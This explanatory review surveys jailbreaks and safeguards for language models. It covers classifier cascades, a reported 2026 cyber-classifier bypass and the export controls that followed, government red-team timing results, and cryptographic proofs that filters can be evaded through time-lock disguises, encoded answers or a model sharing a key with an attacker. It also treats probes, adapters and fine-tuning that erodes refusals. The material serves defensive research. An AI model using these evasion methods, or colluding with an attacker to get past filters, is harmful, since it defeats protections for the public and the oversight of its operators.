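According to a footnote in the paper, bounty testers found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two text classifiers, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A zero in a bounty test shows only what those participants achieved with their tools and for that reward, and a better-equipped attacker may do better.

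### What evasion does to the answers

An attacker who gets past the classifiers may get worse answers from the model, because evasion often means making it read or write in an unnatural way, which can interfere with its reasoning. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect by giving Claude Opus 4 the GPQA Diamond science questions under two disguises that attackers had used. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with the other.

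Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the first disguise removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half. The lost accuracy could be a serious obstacle for a novice, because someone who needs the model's expertise would struggle to tell which of its answers are wrong.

But the two disguises reduce the model's ability by very different amounts, and Cunningham and colleagues take this as a warning that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce it less. Government testers report similar evidence in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which describes universal jailbreaks that extract forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would provide it. It seems that evasion often reduces a model's ability, but that skilled attackers can largely avoid this.

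### The Fable 5 bypass of June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a reported bypass of its cybersecurity classifiers led to the model's suspension. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. On the evening of June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

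In its statement that day, Anthropic wrote that the order gave no details of the security concern, and that the demonstration the company had reviewed involved a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Lawrence (2026), however, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, relays a senior official's view that the controls followed from the company's response to the government's concerns. If so, the technique may have been only part of the reason for the controls.

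Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin.

Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models is a sensible way to judge the harm, since an attacker gains nothing from help that an unrestricted model would also provide. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and the comparison covers only the vulnerabilities that the Amazon researchers looked for. It does not show whether the same technique would have worked on harder vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find, which is what a government would most want to know.

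The new classifier's success rate of over 99% applies only to the reported technique and doesn't predict how it would do against others. Poireault reports that, according to Anthropic, the model may give some information in the remaining cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but the company gives no success rates or hours of effort that would let outsiders compare this verdict with other tests.

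The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after its review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 returned the next day. By Anthropic's own account, programmers now got more false alarms because of protection against a bypass that had given attackers nothing new.

### A scale for severity

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale that scores each jailbreak on four axes. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

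| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The first or second prompt works |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | Anyone can find it online |

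The first two axes concern what an attacker gains, and the other two concern how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. A jailbreak can score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization, or the reverse, because the first is about skill in cybersecurity and the second is about skill in using language models.

The scores add up to a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level but not lower it. They can raise it, for instance, if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0.

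Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw when it became public in December 2021 would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

If Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right, the Amazon finding would also score at or near zero for capability gain. The report might then count as informational, even though it led to the worldwide suspension of two models.

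The draft's best idea, the moving baseline, is also its weakest point. It focuses the score on what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing options. But those options include other companies' models, so as poorly guarded models become more capable, jailbreaks of well-guarded ones will score lower, and each developer can truthfully say that its own failure added little. Adding up the axes is also questionable, because a technique that adds little but is public and easy to use can get the same total as one that adds a great deal but is hard to find. The second may be much more dangerous in the hands of a capable group. The power to raise a jailbreak's level exists partly for such cases, but someone has to decide to use it.

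### Government tests of how much effort it takes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests companies' safeguards by trying to break them. By late 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tried, so it reports how long its experts needed. For two leading models released six months apart, the time they needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The experts used an already public jailbreak on the earlier model but had to develop a new one for the later model. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

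The institute's experts needed seven hours to succeed once, whereas the 1,736 hours in Anthropic's bounty test are the combined time of all participants, including the many who failed. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable. A closer comparison is with the 30 hours that the one successful tester reported, though that success was narrower and against a different system.

The improvement is also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the institute (Davies, 2025), gives a figure of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. One reason is that extra classifiers often cover only one subject. Another is that biological weapons have few innocent uses, so a company can block more without annoying its customers. The institute also found that models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak, even within a protected subject.

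More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the variation to how much work companies put into their defences.

Cybersecurity safeguards remained easier to bypass in 2026. The institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the news site The Decoder. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied for the test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that these included tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

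For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that the institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The testers had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning they knew or could see more about the system than an ordinary user can.

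An outside test published the same month looks much more favourable. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. It found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000. Costs differed between models by a factor of more than a hundred, so the weakest would have cost roughly $140 or less to jailbreak.

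The two results for GPT-5.6 can both be right. The institute's experts had privileged access and tested the safeguards before launch, while OpenAI was still fixing what they found, so their result is the better guide to what a well-informed expert team can do. FAR.AI set a limit on cost, so its result is the better guide to what an outsider with a modest budget can do.

OpenAI has since worked on the model itself as well as its classifiers. It reports that, before any classifier acts, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one prompt that works.

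## Is there a limit in principle to what a filter can catch?

By late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had got past every system it had tested, but no number of successful attacks can show whether better engineering would have stopped them. Some computer scientists have turned to proofs to find out whether any filter (a classifier that blocks text), however well trained, could catch everything harmful without blocking everything else.

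### Programs whose behaviour nobody can predict

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic rules from semantic ones. A syntactic rule, such as a ban on a list of slurs, concerns the characters in a text, and a simple search can enforce it. Safety classifiers enforce semantic rules, such as a ban on instructions for tax fraud, which concern what the text means.

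Language models often write programs. By Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. Behaving as malware is such a property, so no filter can correctly sort all programs into malware and harmless software.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, still open when the paper appeared in November 2026, holds that no such number exists. Certifying the program as safe would therefore prove the conjecture. Someone watching the program run can confirm a violation when it happens, but not that one will never happen.

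Rice's theorem assumes unlimited time and memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real computers. If a program has a time limit, a checker can run it until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't be much faster than that. A program could run the checker on the program's own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, and any checker that answers early leaves the program time to do this.

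Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Of 2.2 million random programs that Pérez-Acle generated, 1.6% performed the forbidden action. A trial run of eight steps missed up to 30.2% of these, depending on the program's length, but a run of 128 steps missed none. Random programs are a poor stand-in for software that an AI system writes, so these figures mean little outside the experiment.

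A checker can also avoid dangerous errors by rejecting every program it cannot prove safe. The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before an operating system's kernel runs them, works this way. However, this approach also rejects some safe programs. In a test on miniature programs, a crude rule of this type never accepted an unsafe program, but the share of safe ones it accepted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the programs grew from three possible states to five. With its safety margin, Anthropic similarly blocks some harmless text to avoid dangerous errors, but without proof that the text it allows is safe.

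Glukhov and colleagues have another argument, which also holds for short texts and ordinary computers. Suppose the model can encode its answer so that the user can decode it but the filter can't. The encoded answer is as harmful as the original, and any innocent-looking text might be a harmful one in encoded form. A filter that reads only the answer and must rule out any possibility of harm therefore has to block everything or nothing.

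Real filters can block what is probably harmful without excluding every possibility. The paper also concedes that its proof does not cover a filter that considers prompt and answer together, as the exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues does. The request for an encoded answer normally appears in the prompt, so such a filter has access to it.

### When the filter has less computing power than the model

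In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to derive a different obstacle for filters that read prompts. They define a prompt filter as an algorithm that either rejects each prompt or passes it to the model. Its designers can try any prompts on the model while they train the filter, but the filter cannot use the model's parameters. It must run much faster than the model and pass nearly all prompts from some varied source of harmless ones.

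The proof depends on computational indistinguishability. Two sources of prompts are computationally indistinguishable to a class of filters if every filter F in the class treats them almost alike:

|P(F passes a harmless prompt) − P(F passes a disguised harmful prompt)| ≤ ε

Here ε is tiny. The prompts may have entirely different meanings, but no filter in the class has enough time to compute anything that reveals the difference. If ε is 0.001 and a filter passes 99% of harmless prompts, it passes at least 98.9% of the disguised harmful ones. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because it blocks harmless and disguised harmful prompts at nearly the same rate.

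Ball and colleagues show that such disguises can exist, assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many processors working in parallel. In the standard version, from 1996, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two secret primes.

For example, let n be 33 and start from 2. Ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and finally 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 33 is 3 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 leaves 4, and 2⁴ is 16. In a real puzzle, n is too large for anyone else to factor. Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut of their own, but cryptographers have looked for one for decades without success.

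Ball and colleagues prove that a harmful request locked in such a puzzle can be hidden in a prompt that looks ordinary. The locked request looks like random noise to anyone without time to solve the puzzle, and harmless writing also contains a good deal of randomness in its choice of words. The filter would have to solve the puzzle to detect the request, but it has to finish running before it could do that. The model has more time, so it can recover the request and answer it.

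The researchers prove that some model would behave like this, and they construct one for the purpose. They admit that its behaviour may be contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, a thief took over $60 million from the Ethereum network through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) also describes a later experiment in which several commercial chatbots could interpret requests in a much simpler disguise, but their filters could not.

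That experiment shows that the gap in computing power matters in practice, but not that it is permanent. A developer can train a filter to recognise a simple disguise, and Anthropic's input classifier already blocks some requests of this sort. The headline's "always" overstates the theorem, which does not establish that every model has such a weakness.

If a commercial model did have it, a cascade could be particularly vulnerable. Suppose the first stage is a prompt filter that sends 5.5% of harmless traffic to a better classifier, as Anthropic's probe did. The filter would also send on only about 5.5% of the disguised requests, and the rest would never reach that classifier.

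The theorem does not cover Anthropic's first stage, because a probe reads the model's activations, which may reveal the request once the model has recovered it. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) tries to extend the cryptographic argument to probes. It describes a model in which a secret function determines which inputs trigger bad behaviour, so predicting the triggers would mean breaking the cryptography. But it is only a conjecture that the argument still holds when an observer has full access to the model's internals and not just its behaviour.

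### Could the filter be as strong as the model?

The main theorem does not apply to a filter that can work on a prompt for as long as the model can. The final version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) concludes that filtering requires about as much computing as the model itself, along with access to its internals. It adds that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. The proof does not support the last claim, because it compares how long a filter and a model can work on one prompt and leaves out what a company spends on training and research.

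The 2025 version objects that a filter this strong would need its own safety training, and that a company with a trustworthy filter as capable as its model could use the filter in place of the model. But the filter's job is much narrower than the model's. A developer can train a large model only to judge requests, without also having to make it helpful, and Anthropic's self-assessment already uses the whole guarded model as a judge.

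In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) give some theoretical support for pairing a model with a separate classifier. They prove that if one system reliably produces useful answers and another reliably judges whether answers are harmless, the two can be combined to meet both goals. They expect the judge may have to be about as complex as the system it judges. However, the proof assumes a reliable judge, and building one is the main difficulty.

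Extra computing power would not help a filter against a model that cooperates with the attacker. Ball and colleagues show that if the model and the attacker share a secret key, harmful prompts can get past every filter that runs in a feasible amount of time, even one stronger than the model. An ordinary developer has no reason to build such a model, but the result matters to anyone who puts a filter around a model they do not trust.

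Adding refusal training may not overcome a filter's limits either. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) argues that training which only adjusts the probabilities of answers inherits the computational limits of the external filter it is combined with.

### Answers whose harm appears only later

Reading the answer can expose a request that was hidden in the prompt, but Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about the limits of output filters, even those with more computing power than the model. The theorem applies when neither the model nor the filter can directly measure how harmful an answer is. The true measure of harm represents the answer's eventual effects in the world, and evaluating it may take far more computing than either system has. Ball and colleagues suggest a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion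 of certain clients as an example of harm that is hard to recognise.

They accept that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore applies poorly to plain instructions for making a nerve agent, because a chemist could identify them from the text.

Villa and colleagues also note that the proof changes the model and the measure of harm together, so that the new model's answers contain hidden messages that the filter cannot detect and only the new measure can unlock. The theorem thus shows that some standard of harm defeats every efficient filter, which is much weaker than showing that filters must fail by the standards a company actually uses. It is more relevant to a model that tries to deceive its overseers, or to a recipient willing to spend a long time decoding an answer.

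### What a filter is worth without a guarantee

These proofs all concern the worst case. They show that a harmful text can get past a filter, but not how many people could produce one. Few would-be criminals have a cryptographer's skills, and even Anthropic's paid testers rarely got past its final system.

A fallible filter helps less the more times an attacker can try. If it stops 95% of attempts, someone who tries once has a 5% chance of getting through, but someone who makes 100 independent attempts will get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The filter still slows that attacker and gives the operator many failed attempts to notice. It loses much of this value if a successful attacker publishes the method, at least until the operator retrains the filter.

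Glukhov and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own proofs. They write that machine learning can make defences harder to bypass, but they want companies to treat misuse as a security problem. Computer security has long used access restrictions and user monitoring to manage problems that have no complete solution.

### Harmless answers that add up to a harmful one

An attacker may not need to defeat the filter. Glukhov and colleagues point out that ransomware consists of functions that are harmless on their own, such as file encryption, which backup software also uses. A user could obtain these functions in separate conversations and assemble them into ransomware, even if the filter judged each conversation correctly. Glukhov and colleagues trace the idea to Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which several robots together poison a person, each by doing something that seems harmless.

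This requires the user to know what the parts are and how they fit together. A novice who needs the model's expertise may know neither, although the model might also explain some of the structure.

In a follow-up, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much an attacker learns from a whole series of answers:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

Here p_before and p_after are the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question, before and after the series. With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts as 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but counts as only 0.02, because the attacker still has little confidence in the answer.

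They tested this on WMDP questions that the guard model Llama Guard 3 had flagged as unsafe. A small Mistral model acted as the attacker and questioned a larger model, while Llama Guard checked the larger model's inputs and outputs. On biology, innocent-looking questions produced an average leakage of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for an established jailbreak method, and triggered 0.34 flags per attack, compared with 1.15. On chemistry, the difference in leakage for the same attacker could be due to chance. Each question concerns a single fact, so the test provides little evidence about whether somebody could assemble a long procedure this way.

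An operator could limit the total leakage by withholding some answers at random. If each answer leaks at most ε and the answers do not reinforce one another, k answers leak at most kε. Suppose the most revealing answer would leak 1 unit, and the operator wants to keep the total over 50 questions below 0.5. The average leakage per question must be below 0.01, so the system can answer fewer than one in 100 of the questions subject to random withholding.

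Legitimate users would also lose 99% of the answers to those questions. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any method that guarantees a limit on leakage must cause some loss of this kind, to the extent that useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. They compare the problem to data privacy, where researchers removed names from data sets and then found that combinations of the remaining details could still identify people.

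### The same question from two people

The innocent parts of a harmful project are often questions that many people ask for good reasons. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives an example: "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A vaccine researcher might send this question, and so might somebody who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. The operator wants to answer the researcher and refuse the other person.

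| What the filter does | Researcher | Would-be attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the question | Correct | Miss |
| Blocks the question | False positive | Correct |

If a researcher and an attacker send the same question, a filter that reads only the text must treat them alike and will be wrong about one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the filter blocks the question with probability b, it wrongly blocks the researcher with probability b and wrongly answers the attacker with probability 1 − b, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1.

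A filter cannot distinguish between two people who send the same question, one meaning harm and the other not, because the text does not contain the information that separates them. This limit does not depend on cryptography or a contrived model, and it holds even for a filter with unlimited computing power. The filter can use only an estimate of how many people who send the question mean harm. If one in 10,000 does, a filter that always passes the question is right in 99.99% of cases but stops no attackers.

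The researcher could explain what the answer is for, but the attacker can invent the same explanation. As Wybitul notes, this weakens any safeguard that infers a user's purpose from the conversation, including the model's own refusal training.

The operator has options between a full answer and a refusal. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) suggests an explanation that leaves out details somebody could act on. In its tests, a filter that read only the request blocked many harmful requests written to resemble legitimate ones. The study did not measure how many legitimate requests the same filter would block, so its results don't show whether the filter can distinguish the two or would block both.

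People also disagree about such requests. In the study's survey, 12.6% of participants leaned towards refusing an ambiguous request connected with gaslighting, and 66.3% leaned towards refusing one connected with bomb-making. Between 20% and 40% were neutral or unsure about each.

A limited explanation may satisfy a student who asks about viral proteins, but a vaccine researcher probably needs the details it leaves out. To give those details to the researcher but not to an attacker, the operator needs evidence from outside the request, such as a check on who is asking.

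## What is gained by combining the layers?

No single layer stops every attack, so developers use several and hope they fail on different attacks. The less their failures overlap, the more this helps.

Suppose refusal training fails on 10% of attacks and a classifier fails on 5%. Out of 1,000 attacks, the model would answer 100 and the classifier would miss 50. If the failures are independent, the classifier misses 5 of the 100 attacks that the model would answer, so 0.5% of all attacks succeed. If all 50 of the classifier's misses are among those 100, 5% of all attacks succeed, and refusal training adds no protection beyond the classifier's.

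Let p and q be the two failure rates and r the correlation between the failures. The share of attacks that get past both layers is

pq + r√(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

If two layers have failure rates of 10% and 5% and fail independently, both fail in 0.5% of cases. Even a modest correlation of 0.2 between their failures raises that rate to about 1.8%.

However, overlap between the layers reduces the total number of false alarms. If two layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, together they block 1% when they block the same requests and 2% when they have none in common.

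Attackers look for prompts on which all the layers fail. They drop the prompts that the model refuses, so refusal training does little against the attacks they end up using. When Sharma and colleagues replayed bounty testers' prompts without any classifiers, refusal training lowered the success rate only from 16% to 14%.

The gain also depends on what an attacker can learn from a failed attempt. If 0.5% of prompts get past both layers, finding one takes about 200 tries on average. An attacker who can tell which layer stopped an attempt might work on each separately, taking about 10 tries for the model and 20 for the classifier, or 30 in all, provided that getting past one layer doesn't undo what worked against the other.

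### Do a probe and a text classifier miss the same attacks?

Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap between three classifiers: a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and another built from a model about a third the size of Haiku 4.5. They used the same set of old attack exchanges as when they tested the probe alone.

When ranking exchanges from least to most suspicious, the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than the two text classifiers did, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. One explanation is that the probe uses the guarded model's internal representation of the text, while each text classifier has to form its own. This is more likely than the probe being worse, because the probe almost matched the Haiku classifier when used alone.

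The researchers then averaged the scores of each pair. Suppose a disguised request scores −1 with the text classifier and 4 with the probe, and the system blocks anything above 0. The average is 1.5, so the system blocks the request, which the text classifier alone would have passed. If both scores were −1, the average would also be −1 and the request would still pass.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier let through far fewer attacks than either did alone, while combining the two text classifiers helped only a little. Every system's threshold was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so the improvement did not come from flagging more of them. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are. For the probe and the Haiku classifier, though, equal weights worked almost as well.

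This is good evidence that the two kinds of classifier complement each other on existing attacks. It is weaker evidence about new attacks, because nobody had selected these prompts for getting past both classifiers.

Combining the two in a cascade also saves compute. On the attack data, a probe followed by the Haiku classifier let through fewer attacks than the Haiku classifier alone, with a hundredth of the compute. That saving requires the probe to send only about 1% of traffic to the classifier. In Anthropic's month-long trial it sent 5.5%, which would reduce compute about 18-fold.

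### Sending dangerous prompts to a safer version of the model

Instead of blocking, a detector can trigger a fallback to a weaker model, as Anthropic's does. *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* (Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the same model and switching on a safety adapter only for flagged prompts.

Mistral 7B answered 50% of the prompts in a jailbreak test set unsafely. An adapter trained on similar prompts cut this to 3% but lowered the model's score on exam questions. Applying the adapter at partial strength restored some ability but made the model less safe, and no setting kept both. With a good detector, the model could answer harmless prompts without the adapter and keep its full ability on them.

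In a comparison of several detectors, Llama Guard detected 56% of the jailbreak prompts. Mistral itself detected 84% when asked whether a prompt was safe, although it would have answered half of such prompts unsafely. A model can therefore detect harmful prompts that it fails to refuse, which helps explain why a classifier that reads a model's activations can add to the model's own refusals.

A small network that read only the activations at the prompt's last token did slightly better, catching 87% of the jailbreak prompts and wrongly flagging 1% of the exam questions. A larger detector that read the activations at every token caught 95% of the jailbreak prompts but wrongly flagged 15% of the exam questions.

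Chrabąszcz and colleagues measured the adapter and the detectors separately, so the performance of the whole system has to be estimated. If the small network flags 87% of dangerous prompts, the adapter answers 3% of those unsafely, and the original model answers half of the other 13% unsafely, the total is

0.87 × 3% + 0.13 × 50% ≈ 9%

That is three times the rate with the adapter always on. The true figure could be from about 3% to 16%, depending on whether the prompts the detector misses are the ones the model answers unsafely.

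### Adapters that detect and correct

In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025), Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple built both parts as detachable adapters. Each adapter is a small network that runs beside the main model and reads its activations without changing them. This avoids a problem with steering vectors, which change the activations that a detector needs to read, so the detector may need a separate run of the model.

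Krishna and colleagues tested detection on Qwen2.5 7B, measuring the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. On unsafe prompts, an adapter with about 25 million parameters reached 0.93, compared with 0.90 for a separate guard model of the same size. The gap was much larger for false statements in summaries, at 0.88 against 0.61. A separate guard as large as Qwen itself did about as well as the adapter but doubled the computation. They caution that they may not have found the best way to train the large guard.

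To make answers safer, they used a second adapter that predicts scores for the next word and mixed these with the main model's scores:

final scores = λ × model's scores + (1 − λ) × adapter's scores

The adapter has no effect when λ is 1. A detector sets λ to 1 for prompts that look safe and to a lower value for the others.

The researchers tested this on Zephyr 7B, a model without explicit safety training. The StrongREJECT benchmark measures how specific and convincing a model's answers to forbidden requests are, and MT-Bench measures the quality of ordinary conversation.

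| Method | Reduction in StrongREJECT score | MT-Bench score kept | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning with an adapter | 93% | 90% | None |
| Small side adapter, always on | 45% | 91% | Under 1% |
| Small side adapter with a detector | 93% | 98% | Under 2% |
| Copy of the last two layers, always on | 86% | 92% | About 6% |
| Copy of the last two layers with a detector | 83% | About 100% | Under 8% |

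The small side adapter with a detector looks best, but part of its 93% may come from how safety was measured. The detector switched the adapter on at full strength, which produces poor text. This hardly affects the MT-Bench score, because MT-Bench prompts seldom trigger the detector. StrongREJECT gives low scores to unhelpful answers whether or not they are refusals. Dong and colleagues found the same problem in edited models whose gibberish counted as safe. The copied layers produce good text even at full strength, so their 83% is more convincing.

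### Patches that can be sent like software updates

Operators may want to fix one fault in a model they already run without replacing the whole model. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses a policy patch, a sequence of 50 learned vectors that the system places before every prompt. The vectors take the place of words but need not correspond to actual words. For Llama 2 7B, a patch has about 200,000 parameters, 0.003% of the model's total, and takes up 4.7 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the model.

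To train a patch, the researchers collect answers from a safer model, which can come from a different model family. They first adjust the vectors until the faulty model imitates these answers, then adjust them further with preference training, which makes the safer model's answers more likely than the faulty model's own. Imitation alone made the model only slightly safer, and preference training alone damaged its fluency.

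On Llama 2 7B, a patch reduced a toxicity score by 69%, and an ordinary adapter with 200 times as many parameters reduced it by 73%. The patch slowed the model by 2.5%, while the adapter slowed it by 24%. An operator can avoid the adapter's delay by merging the adapter into the model's weights, but it is then harder to remove.

The most striking results came from models with seven to nine billion parameters that the researchers had deliberately made too compliant. These models gave unsafe answers to about 70% of 320 harmful requests before patching and to none afterward. But the researchers used Llama Guard 3 both to select the training examples and to judge the answers. Each patched model's fluency score also exactly matched the safer model's, probably because both gave the same stock refusals. The test measured only safety and fluency, so it does not show how often the patched models would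 refuse harmless requests.

Patches for different faults combine badly. Arif and colleagues made one patch against toxicity and another against gender bias, both for Llama 2 7B. With the toxicity patch alone, 43% of test prompts produced at least one toxic answer in 25 attempts. Averaging the two patches raised this to 100%, the same as with no patch. Training a second patch on top of the first and using both gave 83%, which doesn't fit well with the paper's claim that patches can be combined by simply concatenating them. The best method trained a single patch on toxicity and then on bias, with toxicity examples mixed in. This nearly eliminated gendered wording, but 58% of prompts still produced at least one toxic answer.

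### When customising a model weakens its refusals

Layers can also interfere when someone fine-tunes the model for a new task. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that ten harmful training examples were enough to undo the refusal training of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat. Harmless training data also weakened refusals, though less.

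Later work shows how much the effect depends on the fine-tuning data. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on ordinary tasks such as mathematics, news classification and following instructions. Across three sets of harmful prompts, the average rate of harmful answers rose from 0.2–5% to 19–31%. On one set, the Llama model gave harmful answers to 0.8% of prompts after training on news classification and 85.6% after training on a large collection of general instructions.

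One explanation that Aliev and colleagues cite is that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of an answer. Training that changes how answers begin can then weaken refusal, even if that training is unrelated to safety. Training on general instructions may be especially damaging because it teaches the model to do whatever the user asks.

The loss matters less if another layer does not depend on the model. In Aliev and colleagues' tests, Llama gave harmful answers to 4.0% of prompts in another test set before fine-tuning and to 22.4% afterwards. With an independent classifier that misses 5% of such cases, the combined rate would rise from 0.2% to 1.1%, still more than a fivefold increase but far below 22%.

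Probes and edits may not be independent in this way. Fine-tuning changes the activations that a probe reads, and if it changes earlier layers, it can also shift the input vectors that a located edit such as ROME responds to. An edit can also disturb a probe. A probe trained before an RMU edit was not trained on the scrambled activations that RMU produces for hazardous text, although a probe trained afterwards might detect them easily. So it seems wise to train the probe last, or at least to retest it then.

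It is less clear how often a probe fails for this reason. Aliev and colleagues did not test a probe from the original model on a fine-tuned one. They did apply detectors made for models fine-tuned with adapters, unchanged, to models whose parameters had all been fine-tuned for the same four tasks. Harmful answers stayed at or below 0.1%. This suggests detectors can still work after some change in activations, but both versions were trained on the same data, so their activations may have shifted in similar ways.

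### Repairing a customised model

The simplest remedy is to teach the model to refuse again. *Safety at One Shot* reports that fine-tuning on a single safety example fully restores refusal without reducing the model's usefulness. When Aliev and colleagues tried this method, it restored most refusals but often made the model worse at the new task.

Their own method leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and adds a side network with 3–4% as many parameters. The side network reads the model's activations and sends harmful prompts to a refusal. Training a new side network for every customised model would be slow, so they trained another network to generate them. They trained this generator on 18 fine-tuned models, each with its own side network. For a new model, the operator runs 50 prompts from the new task and averages the activations at each layer. The generator then produces a side network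 from these averages in one step.

The table gives average task accuracy over 12 tasks, and the share of harmful answers on the BeaverTails test set.

| | Llama 3 8B: accuracy | Llama 3 8B: harmful answers | Qwen2 7B: accuracy | Qwen2 7B: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 47.7% | 4.0% | 53.4% | 3.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 69.3% | 22.4% | 73.0% | 19.2% |
| Repaired with one safety example | 54.0% | 0.7% | 66.6% | 4.9% |
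| Guarded by the generated side network | 68.5% | 0.1% | 72.8% | 0.1% |

The side network did much better here, but Aliev and colleagues ran the competing method themselves and may not have found its best settings. Some losses also don't show in their averages. On Llama, for example, accuracy on news classification fell from 94.1% to 90.6%. The harmless prompts came from the tasks the models had been customised for, so the results don't show how the side network would handle harmless questions that look dangerous. As with any separate classifier, anyone who runs a private copy of the model can leave the side network out.

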